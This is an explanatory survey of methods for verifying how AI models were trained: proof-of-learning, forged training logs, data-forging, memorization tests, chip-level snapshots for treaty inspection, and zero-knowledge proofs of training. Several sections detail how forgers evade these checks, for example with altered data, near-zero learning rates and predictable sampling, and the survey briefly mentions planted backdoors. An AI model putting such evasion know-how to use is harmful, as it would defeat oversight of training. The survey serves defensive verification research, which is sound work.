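**Reproducing the owner's log.** The argument against this rests on numerical noise. With noise z(t), a training step becomes

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t)) + z(t).

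The paper uses entropy to measure the uncertainty that the noise adds. An entropy of n bits corresponds to 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes. If the noise is independent from step to step and always follows the same distribution, each step adds the same amount of entropy, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even at one bit per step, a run of 78,000 steps would have 2^78,000 possible paths, so a thief has practically no chance of reproducing the owner's path by chance.

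This makes the intermediate weights the trainer's secret. But in this part of the argument, the noise that prevents the verifier from reproducing a run exactly also protects the trainer. If the training is fully deterministic, z is zero and the theorem gives no protection. The random seeds and the batch order are then the secret, and anyone who obtains them along with the data can recreate the log exactly, but only by repeating the whole run.

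A thief can use any log that passes verification, not just the owner's, so the large number of possible paths doesn't prove that finding one of them takes a lot of computation.

**Running training backwards.** The thief knows the final weights, so an obvious approach is to work back from them. This is easy in the one-weight example. If the last value is 1.464, the one before it satisfies 0.8w + 0.6 = 1.464, so it was 1.08. Repeating the calculation gives 0.6 and then 0, so the thief recovers the whole log.

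Nobody knows a formula for calculating a deep network's earlier weights from its later ones. The gradient depends on the earlier weights, which the thief is trying to find. The thief has to guess them, compute a training step from the guess, measure how far the result is from the known weights, and improve the guess. Each guess takes at least as much computation as one training step, so going back through the same number of steps should take at least as much as training did. In tests on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, going backwards took about ten times as many gradient computations as going forwards.

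The thief could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps. When Jia and colleagues ran LeNet-5 backwards for 50 steps, the errors grew quickly at any learning rate above 0.0001. When they ran the two larger networks backwards for 50 steps, the normalized error was 0.048 for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps. A tolerance of a hundredth of the reference distance would reject both reversed runs. The released code's default ℓ2 tolerance would accept both, so the experiment supports the scheme only if the verifier sets δ strictly. The weights at the beginning of the reversed runs also failed the test for random starting weights, which is a separate obstacle for the thief.

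The paper has a second theorem about entropy, under which the reversed process has at least as much entropy as ordinary training. It has strictly more if several different sets of earlier weights could have led to the same later ones. The paper suggests that this condition holds for deep networks but leaves the question to future work.

**Steering a new run towards the stolen weights.** The thief could train a new network and add a term to the loss that pulls it towards the stolen model. But the log must declare the loss function, which would reveal the theft because it contains the final weights before training has reached them. The thief could instead try to change the training examples to produce the same pull. The added term doesn't depend on the data, so its gradient with respect to the data is zero and can't be used to work out how to change the examples. Searching without gradients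 took far more computation than training.

### What is proved and what is not

In the abstract, Jia and colleagues write that their analyses and experiments show that forging a log takes at least as much work as training. The support for the separate parts of this claim varies:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The number of possible training paths grows exponentially | Proved, if the noise in every step is independent and follows the same distribution |
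| The reversed process has at least as much entropy as training | Proved under the same assumption |
| The reversed process has strictly more entropy | Hypothesis |
| Running training backwards costs at least as much as training | Conjecture, with an argument about cost per step and tests on three networks |
| A verifier can reproduce short segments closely | Experiments on two networks |
| Checking the largest updates exposes two joined logs | Experiments on two networks |
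| Every other way of forging a log costs at least as much as training | Neither proved nor tested |

The conjecture covers only thieves who run training backwards with numerical root-finding methods, the guess-and-improve procedure described above. The paper gives reasons why several other approaches should fail, but these don't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. The ownership claim depends on the last row of the table, which is therefore its weak point.

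*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, acknowledges that the original work contained no formal security analysis. It also calls the original assumption about noise oversimplified, because it leads to a single tolerance for the whole run. By then, other researchers had described a way to forge a log with less computation than training requires. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) attributes the success of such attacks to the tolerance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists proof of learning as an unsolved problem in verification.

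## Forged training logs that pass the check

The first published forgery appeared in the same year as the scheme. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks by a thief who has the final weights and the training data and wants to produce a passing log with less work than training. The attacks require that the thief can alter the training data, as Jia and colleagues had allowed, and that the verifier does not know the true data beforehand. The paper gives the example of two hospitals that share patient data but train separately. If one later claims the other's model, it knows the data but the arbiter does not.

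### Altering the data to fit invented checkpoints

In honest training, the data determine the next checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues choose the checkpoints first, then alter the training pictures until the recomputed segment ends within the allowed distance of the next chosen checkpoint. They adapted the method from adversarial examples, which are pictures with invisible changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

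The first version of the attack trains a new network honestly for a while, then uses one altered batch to jump to the stolen model. It failed on CIFAR-10, where the normalized error was 0.28 after about as much computing time as honest training, compared with 0.03 for an honest log. Fang and colleagues could not get their own version to work either. They point out that a CIFAR picture contains only 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 contains about 270,000. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a batch of 128 pictures contains about 393,000 numbers.

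In the second version, the forger places the invented checkpoints so close together that neighbours differ by less than the tolerance. The forger also chooses starting weights that fit the declared random distribution but are as near as possible to the stolen ones. The altered pictures then have to produce almost no change in the weights, a much weaker requirement than in the first version. When the verifier recomputes a segment, the weights barely move and end close enough to the logged checkpoint to pass. The third version saves work by altering all the batches in a segment together.

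Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each step forged with the second version, but the forged log can be far shorter than the 78,000 steps of the original run. If it is too short, the checkpoints are too far apart to pass every distance measure. If it is too long, it costs more than training. The attacks succeeded between these limits:

| Training data | Length of forged log, second version | Length of forged log, third version |
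|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 4,000 steps | 1,000 to 6,000 steps |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,300 to 1,700 steps | 1,500 to 4,000 steps |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, a larger picture collection | 500 to 3,000 steps | 500 to 18,000 steps |

The compute needed to forge a log rises roughly in proportion to the log's length, so on CIFAR-10 the second version of the attack could produce a passing log with about a quarter of the compute of training, and the third with about a sixth. On CIFAR-100, the second version saved only about a quarter of the compute. The attacks also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of CIFAR-10, so a verifier could not detect them by looking for altered copies of the same pictures.

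### Whether the first attacks were fair

Fang and colleagues agree that the original check is insecure but object that these attacks target a weak version of it. On CIFAR-100, the forger saves a checkpoint every 100 steps (k = 100) and is allowed a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance (δ = 0.1). They argue that the verifier should set the checkpointing interval. When they reduced both values by a factor of ten, the search for suitable pictures no longer converged. Gradients very close to zero are hard to produce, partly because training software adds small constants for numerical stability, which keep the loss above zero even when the network's output is perfect.

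A careful verifier can therefore block the second version by requiring frequent checkpoints and a tight tolerance. But Zhang and colleagues used settings no looser than the defaults in Jia and colleagues' released code, where the tolerance is about a sixth of the reference distance for ResNet-50. Fang and colleagues also object that the earlier forger knows the tolerance, although their own forger knows it too.

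### Many false steps, each below the tolerance

Fang and colleagues then found a way to exploit the tolerance with less computation. Their forger also spaces the invented checkpoints closely but declares a learning rate close to zero. Training on any data then barely changes the model, so the forger can log random data instead of searching for examples that work.

In the model with a single weight, suppose the stolen weight is 1.464 and the tolerance is 0.01. The forger logs 0, 0.008, 0.016 and so on, reaching 1.464 after 183 steps, and declares a learning rate of 0.000001. The true update at that rate is never more than 0.000006, so each recomputed value is about 0.008 away from the logged one. That is within the tolerance, so all 183 steps pass even though no training took place.

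On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, this forgery passed with a tolerance of 0.008 of the reference distance even when the verifier recomputed every segment, so checking a larger sample is no defence. The forger does one simple calculation per weight for each checkpoint, which Fang and colleagues count as at most one forward pass (running the network once without updating it). An honest training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so with 100 steps between checkpoints the honest trainer does at least 300 times as much work as the forger.

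The attack breaks the assumption that one fixed tolerance suits the whole run. Fang and colleagues propose comparing the error with the size of the update instead. If g is the logged update and g′ the recomputed one, the verifier accepts the segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a number that the verifier chooses. In the example, g is 0.008 and g′ is at most 0.000006, so the error is over a thousand times too large. With α = 1, the rule rejected this forgery and the second version of the earlier attack. It still accepted honest training at a hundredth of the usual learning rate in all five runs.

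The rule still leaves a forger some freedom to steer, because with α = 1 the recomputed update can point almost 60 degrees away from the logged one and still pass. A smaller α would reduce that freedom, but the noise in honest training limits how small it can be. Fang and colleagues do not claim that the rule is optimal.

### Predicting which segments the verifier will check

Their other attack uses the large decoy steps that Jia and colleagues had foreseen. The forger computes only the Q largest updates of each epoch honestly and fills the rest with invented checkpoints. In tests with Q = 5, the verifier chose the genuine segments to check every time.

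The forger has to do only as much real training as the verifier recomputes. If every step has a checkpoint, that is 5 of the 390 steps in an epoch, or 1.3 per cent. Checking more segments in the same predictable way would add as much computation for the verifier as for the forger.

Choosing steps at random works much better. If 385 of the 390 steps in a committed log were invented, a single random draw would pick an invented step 98.7 per cent of the time. The tolerance must still be tight enough to reject that step.

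### What nobody can yet prove

Fang and colleagues conclude that proving proof-of-learning secure requires a better understanding of how deep networks learn. They identify three gaps:

- **The size of honest noise.** For any share of honest steps that the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. Fang and colleagues prove that it exists, but nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware and software.
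- **The choice of segments.** To be certain about a whole log, the verifier needs a smaller set of segments that always includes a false one if the log contains any. Nobody knows how to find such a set.
- **The cost of a valid log.** Knowing the final weights might let a thief find a log in which every step is correct for less work than training. Nobody has proved this impossible.

The evidence on the last point favours the scheme. The successful forgeries described above all contain false steps, and Fang and colleagues failed to build a log without any false steps using less computation than honest training. They took a new network and measured how a training step on each example in the dataset would move it. No example brought it closer to the stolen model, either at the start or after 200 epochs. When they altered the data to steer the network towards the stolen weights, this often interfered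 with ordinary learning. A specially designed optimizer brought the weights steadily closer, but they were still far from the stolen ones after as much computation as honest training.

The conclusion does not apply equally to every form of recomputation, because Fang and colleagues assume that noise is always present. If the verifier can reproduce every bit, it needs no tolerance, and the first gap disappears. Any false segment then fails when the verifier recomputes it. Simple counting gives the chance that a random sample misses a given amount of forgery, without any theory of learning.

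Even if the verifier recomputes steps exactly, a forger who can choose the starting weights, data or batch order might find a way to produce a valid log with less computation than honest training takes. If the protocol fixes all of these beforehand, only one log is valid. The forger would then need a faster way to compute the same steps, rather than any sequence of steps that ends at the stolen model.

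The thief in this analysis starts with the finished weights. If the real trainer had published a dated hash of each checkpoint during training, the thief could not produce hashes with equally early dates. Fang and colleagues recommend timestamps and commitments to the data, but they discuss them for when the trainer submits the log. Publishing hashes during training would not stop a dishonest trainer who already had the weights from inventing a run and publishing its hashes at a believable pace, so the verifier would still have to recompute some segments.

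### Forging the history of the data

Unlike a thief, a trainer under audit has the original log and has already done the computation, but may want to hide what data the model learned from. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied this problem for unlearning, which means removing the effect of someone's data from a trained model. The reliable method is to retrain without the data. A dishonest trainer could instead keep every checkpoint and change only the log, replacing the batches that contained the data with others that give almost the same gradient.

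This is possible because a batch's gradient is an average over its examples. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary, the chance that a batch's average update differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most

σ² / (b · ε²).

As batches grow, the averages of two random batches from the same source get closer. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can substitute for another approaches 1 as the batch size increases.

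Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet-5, a digit-reading network. By trying random batches of 1,000 pictures and keeping the best match, they reached errors of about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training pictures, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴, so a trainer could claim that the model had never seen the other 59,000. This undermines a log offered as evidence that no undeclared data went in, though they do not present it as an attack on proof-of-learning, whose original purpose was to stop thieves who have no log.

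Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the same method to dispute membership inference, a family of tests that estimate whether a particular example was in the training data. They produced valid counter-evidence for at least 98.8 per cent of the examples in the handwritten-digit set and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10. They counted the counter-evidence as valid if the forged log led to a model very close to the original and membership tests gave the same answers for both models. Checking for errors larger than honest noise would be a harder test.

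Unusual examples are hard to hide because nothing else in the dataset gives a similar gradient. Kong and colleagues prove that, for a simple one-layer classifier trained on one example at a time, no other example can replace one that has a unique feature. This might help detect planted data, though one strange example has little effect on the average gradient of a large batch.

### How forged data compares with honest noise

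Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that the earlier work never compared its errors with the noise in honest training. They measured both on four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones at ordinary precision. For the LeNet network, their results can be set beside the earlier figure:

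| LeNet on handwritten digits | Distance between recomputed and logged weights |
|---|---|
| Honest, same GPU, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Honest, same GPU, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Honest, different GPU, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Honest, different GPU, deterministic settings | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Forged batch, as reported by Thudi and colleagues | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Forged batch, according to Suliman and colleagues | at least 10⁻⁴ |

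The two estimates of the error from a forged batch differ by a factor of at least a hundred. A verifier with the same type of GPU as the trainer could detect the forgery under either estimate. If the GPU is different, the verifier has to accept errors of up to about 10⁻⁶, so the forged batch might pass if Thudi and colleagues' estimate is right. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to set a tolerance without the trainer's type of hardware.

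Replacing a single example is easier than replacing a batch. At bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the error from replacing one example in a batch of 100 was sometimes no larger than the noise in an honest run. But the error varied widely over the run, and it was larger when the network still performed badly on the example, as it often does early in training. Each example is used again in every epoch, so the forger has to replace it successfully every time.

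Developers usually train large models with low precision and large batches, both of which make this kind of forgery easier to hide within a tolerance. None of these studies tested it on a model that large.

Exact recomputation is a stronger defence. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues proved that existing data-forging methods cannot achieve zero error. Suliman and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, searching for an exact substitute amounts to solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but the forger needs one with valid pixel values and labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding one is computationally infeasible.

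Publishing the hash of each batch during training prevents the trainer from swapping in a different batch later, but this does not stop a trainer who planned the deception from the start and published the substitute batch's hash.

### Making forgery unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* has a more modest goal than catching every forged log. Trainers earn payments through a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Each trainer receives a random seed derived from the latest ledger entry and the trainer's identity. The task fixes the data, starting weights and learning rate, so the seed determines the rest of the run. Once the trainer has committed to every checkpoint, the verifier recomputes a random sample of segments and requires an exact match.

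These rules block the earlier attacks because the forger can no longer alter the data, declare a tiny learning rate or predict the sample. A stolen model does not help either, since it came from a different seed. In tests on small networks, forgers succeeded only when they trained some segments honestly and faked the others.

Whether that pays is a matter of arithmetic. Let M be the cost of training, and suppose the reward is 2M, so an honest trainer earns a profit of M. If a trainer computes only a share ρ of the segments and the verifier checks α of them, the expected profit is about

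2M · ρ^α − ρM.

Under the paper's formula, the verifier must check 16 segments of a 1,000-segment run, assuming the verifier is honest and trainers do not race each other for the reward. A trainer who skips a tenth of the work passes less than one time in five and loses money on average. A trainer who fakes a single segment saves 0.001M but gives up about 0.032M in expected reward.

That trainer would still escape detection 98.4 per cent of the time. The scheme deters people who cheat to save money, but it doesn't deter an intruder planting a backdoor, who isn't trying to save computation.

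The scheme also has to give verifiers a reason to check the logs, because if trainers rarely cheat, a verifier can save effort by approving every log without reading it. The protocol therefore has trainers compute some segments with a different permitted seed, and verifiers earn money by identifying those segments. In the tests, trainers computed a fifth of the segments this way.

Its weak point is that it requires an exact match. According to a footnote, different machines and software may round differently, which could be handled by using high precision with a very low tolerance. That would bring back the tolerance that earlier forgers exploited, though a much smaller one. The experiments ran on one computer with a single GPU, so they don't show whether honest logs would pass on other hardware.

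*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) sets out a formal model of dishonest trainers and the ways they can forge a record. Forgers could also combine methods. Reuel and colleagues describe a 2023 protocol that fixes the starting weights and data order and tests what the model has memorized, but note that its designers tried it against only one attack at a time.

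## Proof-of-training-data and checks by an outside inspector

A developer being inspected by a regulator, or by another country under a treaty, is harder to check than someone who stole a model. The developer has the true training log, and it may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide part of that run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term proof-of-training-data for the task of convincing a verifier that a particular dataset, and no other, produced a model. A regulator could then check whether the developer used banned data, exceeded a limit on total training or left out required safety training.

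Choi and colleagues have the trainer hand over a complete log, which they call a training transcript, together with the data and code. The checkpoints must come from the declared data, and the trainer must not be able to find a different dataset that would lead to the same weights. They offer tests for both requirements but do not claim to have proved the tests secure.

### The memorization test

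A verifier can afford to recompute only a few segments, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test cheap enough to run on all of them. They found that a language model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

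where the held-out text comes from the same dataset but plays no part in training. The verifier measures how much M rises between the checkpoints at the start and end of a segment. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2 at both checkpoints, while the loss on a text declared for that segment falls from 3.2 to 3.0. The text's memorization has risen by 0.2. If the trainer invented the second checkpoint, there will usually be no such rise.

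A single text is weak evidence, so the verifier samples about 1 per cent of each segment. To check the declared order, it compares each sampled text's rise with the median rise for texts from the whole dataset. A text from the wrong segment has an even chance of exceeding the median, so the probability that 65 or more of 100 such texts would exceed it is about two in a thousand.

The verifier can also estimate how much declared data the trainer skipped. It finds the range containing the lowest tenth of the rises among held-out texts. About a tenth of any texts the model never trained on will fall in that range, but few of the texts it did train on will. If 4 per cent of a segment's declared texts fall there, the trainer skipped at most about 40 per cent of the segment's declared texts.

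These tests cost about 1.3 per cent of the computation of the training run. The full check combines them with recomputation:

1. The verifier regenerates the starting weights and the data order and compares them with the log.
2. It runs the memorization tests on every segment, and looks for sudden changes in the held-out loss or in how far the weights moved.
3. It recomputes every suspicious segment and a few random ones.

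The random segments matter because a trainer who added undeclared data to every segment would leave none that stood out.

### Fixing the data order in advance

Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the training data to stop the trainer from finding a second dataset that fits. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a number of its own choice and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character anywhere in the dataset changes both.

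Zhang and colleagues' altered pictures worked because the forger designed them for checkpoints it had already chosen. Under this rule, the trainer must fix all the data before it knows what weights training will produce. The rule also prevents a forger from choosing starting weights close to the finished model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding a seed whose run ends near chosen weights would take an impractical number of tries, but they leave a proof to future work.

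The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash those attempts before training begins.

### Which false logs the tests caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

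| False log | Result |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | Caught: the weights jump, and the model has no memory of the earlier segments |
| Invented checkpoints that bridge the gap between two runs | Caught by the memorization test |
| 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's declared data skipped | Flagged by the memorization test, for recomputation to confirm |
| One segment with 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent more data in the form of program code | Missed by the memorization test; caught by an unusually large change in the weights, then by recomputation |
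| A modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments | Missed |
| Small direct edits to the weights | Missed |

The memorization test cannot find undeclared data because the verifier doesn't have that data to test. Recomputation can find even small additions, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. A trainer can make that segment harder to identify by skipping as much declared data as it adds, which hides the unusual change in the weights.

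Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The smallest addition in their experiments was 5 per cent of a GPT-2 segment, or about 25 million tokens. That is dozens of times as much text as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor.

### Snapshots from the chips

A developer could give inspectors an honest log of a permitted model while secretly training a forbidden one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes having the chips themselves keep evidence of what they computed. (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time.) The scheme would work as follows:

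1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses at random moments and hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The firmware stores the hash, and the owner keeps a copy of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner supplies the matching weights and a log of the run that produced them.
5. The verifier checks the log, partly by recomputing segments.

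The snapshots must come at unpredictable times, because otherwise the owner could swap in false weights just before each one. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so a log of a different run is very unlikely to reproduce them. Unlike a commitment alone, the snapshots give the verifier evidence of the computation from a source other than the trainer.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a randomly chosen chip has a chance q of holding an incriminating snapshot, the chance of finding at least one after s inspections is

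1 − (1 − q)^s.

Suppose a treaty limits training to about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and a developer uses twice that. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are incriminating. To complete that half in 30 days, the developer needs about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, q is about 3.6 per cent, so inspecting 63 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of detection. For the same 30-day period and chance of detection, Shavit calculates the number of inspections needed each year:

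| Permitted operations | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³, the size of GPT-3 (2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The scheme is therefore practical only for large runs. Shavit estimates that if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

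Many chips already in use lack the security features that the scheme needs. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for a chip to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

The scheme also needs a reliable way to check the log in step 5. Shavit considers this problem harder than proof-of-learning and leaves it unsolved. Inspectors have one advantage, which is that the trainer has to commit to a log without knowing which tests they will run. The inspectors can therefore keep some of their methods secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

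### A data centre that both sides trust

Recomputing a segment requires the weights, the data and the code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see all of them. A company might give its own government this access, but a state would be very unlikely to give it to a rival.

Shavit proposes using a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The trainer first gives the verifier only hashes. Later, the trainer brings the files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, recomputes the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. The cluster can also check whether the run followed the agreed rules, all without anyone on the verifier's side seeing the weights or data.

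Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include the same idea in a compute accounting scheme. A data centre declares everything its chips have done, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a mutually trusted data centre. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary shared infrastructure "a tall order". However, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme with such a data centre as possible within a few years, given serious effort.

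Each side has reason to fear that the other has tampered with the chips. The trusted data centre also needs hardware that can closely reproduce the original computation, which may mean using the trainer's own type of chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes repeating computations and cross-checking the results, so that the two sides don't need chips they both trust. SolarWinds similarly compares parallel builds so that it doesn't have to trust any one of them. A companion document, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes devices that record network traffic and sealed environments that later examine a random sample of the records.

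Another approach is to put a trusted processor next to every AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing the two in a tamper-proof case, where the processor monitors everything going in and out. It could certify that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact figure. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Petrie and colleagues caution that early versions may have to compromise on security.

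### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies this to the statement that the trainer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. If trainers could prove every step of a run this way, verifiers would not need the secret files or a sample, because an undeclared update anywhere would break the chain of proofs. The proof would still not show that the declared data was harmless.

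To construct a proof, the trainer rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, commits to every value and proves that the equations hold. Many systems use a method called sumcheck, which suits the long sums in a neural network. Suppose the trainer claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1:

1. The trainer sends the sum over y alone, which is 2 + 7x.
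2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 37.
4. The trainer shows in the same way that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 37, until a single value of f is left to check against the commitment.

A trainer who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so a random x drawn from a huge range almost always exposes the lie. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

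Checking such a proof takes far fewer computing resources than producing it. According to a November 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the trainer has to account for every intermediate value, and AI chips are poorly suited to the exact arithmetic that producing the proof requires. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights took about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fitted on one GPU only because the system handled the layers one at a time.

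*zkDL* (2023), which introduced itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, handled image networks with tens of millions of weights. Later systems, including one from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), moved on to language models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove something about the finished model instead. The main results up to late 2026 are:

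| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations tested |

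VeriLoRA's figure of 13 billion needs careful interpretation because the system proves a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, leaving the original weights fixed and training only a small set of additional ones. Even so, proving a fine-tuning step took about a thousand times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving all of Open-1B's 28-day run on the same hardware would take more than 70 years.

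Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead because their proof does not depend on the length of the run. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts it. This order prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but the proof does not show how the model was produced. A thief with stolen weights could produce the same proof, and so could a developer whose model contains a backdoor that the chosen text does not trigger. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving the whole process, and relies instead on how close the model is to the best possible solution.

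*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### The case for proofs at frontier scale

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, blame the high cost on the way earlier systems work. They cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their own design would add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent, mainly because it proves only a random sample of the operations:

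1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step.
3. A device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic between the trainer's machines, as independent evidence that the computation took place.
4. The auditor picks a step and some of its values at random.
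5. The trainer recomputes the step and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen values are correct and match the hashes.

In this spot-check, the trainer does the recomputation and the proof keeps the files secret. It would also keep the training procedure private. The proof would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, whereas earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation. It could also carry a running total of operations, which would help enforce rules such as the EU AI Act's threshold of about 10²⁵ operations. Regulators now rely on developers' own figures for operation counts.

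The auditor checks only a sample of values, which limits what the design can detect. An auditor who checks 4,605 values of a result is practically certain to notice if 1 per cent of the result's values are wrong, but has less than half a per cent chance of noticing if only one in a million is wrong. In both cases, the auditor must also have chosen the training step that contains the wrong values.

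The overhead estimate is for a dense model of 405 billion weights, which uses all its weights for every token. The largest part comes from making training deterministic, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. With long inputs, the slowest part of the computation can take 23 to 82 per cent longer, and one common way of splitting a model across GPUs has no efficient deterministic version yet.

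Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the hashing to add another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Xia and colleagues cite an existing fine-tuning system that had an overhead of 11 to 36 per cent. It commits to intermediate results and later recomputes a sample in trusted hardware. The designs differ, but the comparison suggests that the estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent needs testing. Liu and Sharma also fingerprint every step and recompute only a few, without zero-knowledge proofs.

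Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is proving backpropagation (calculating the gradients) for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. That claim seems to conflict with VeriLoRA and *zkDL*, which they also cite, unless they mean proofs of the actual floating-point arithmetic.

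The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models are increasingly important at the frontier. Xia and colleagues' survey lists their paper under a more cautious title, beginning "Proposals and challenges", which fits the paper's contents better.

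## SciCheck and ReplayAudit: recomputing a random sample of segments

Two systems from November 2026 verify training by recomputation, without zero-knowledge proofs or special chips. SciCheck (Nguyen et al.) is for scientists who need to confirm that a colleague trained a model as described, and ReplayAudit (Xia et al.) is for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. In both, the verifier recomputes a random sample of segments from the run, and the chance of catching a given amount of cheating can be calculated by simple counting.

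### Why the draw comes last

ReplayAudit's protocol has five stages:

1. The client and the trainer agree on the base model, the data, the settings and the rule for choosing the sample, and they publish hashes that fix this agreement.
2. During training, the trainer commits to a record of every step and saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. When training ends, the trainer seals the log by publishing hashes that cover all the records, and the verifier confirms that it has received them.
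4. The verifier draws a random sample of steps.
5. The trainer hands over the checkpoints and batches for those steps, and the verifier compares them with the hashes and recomputes the steps.

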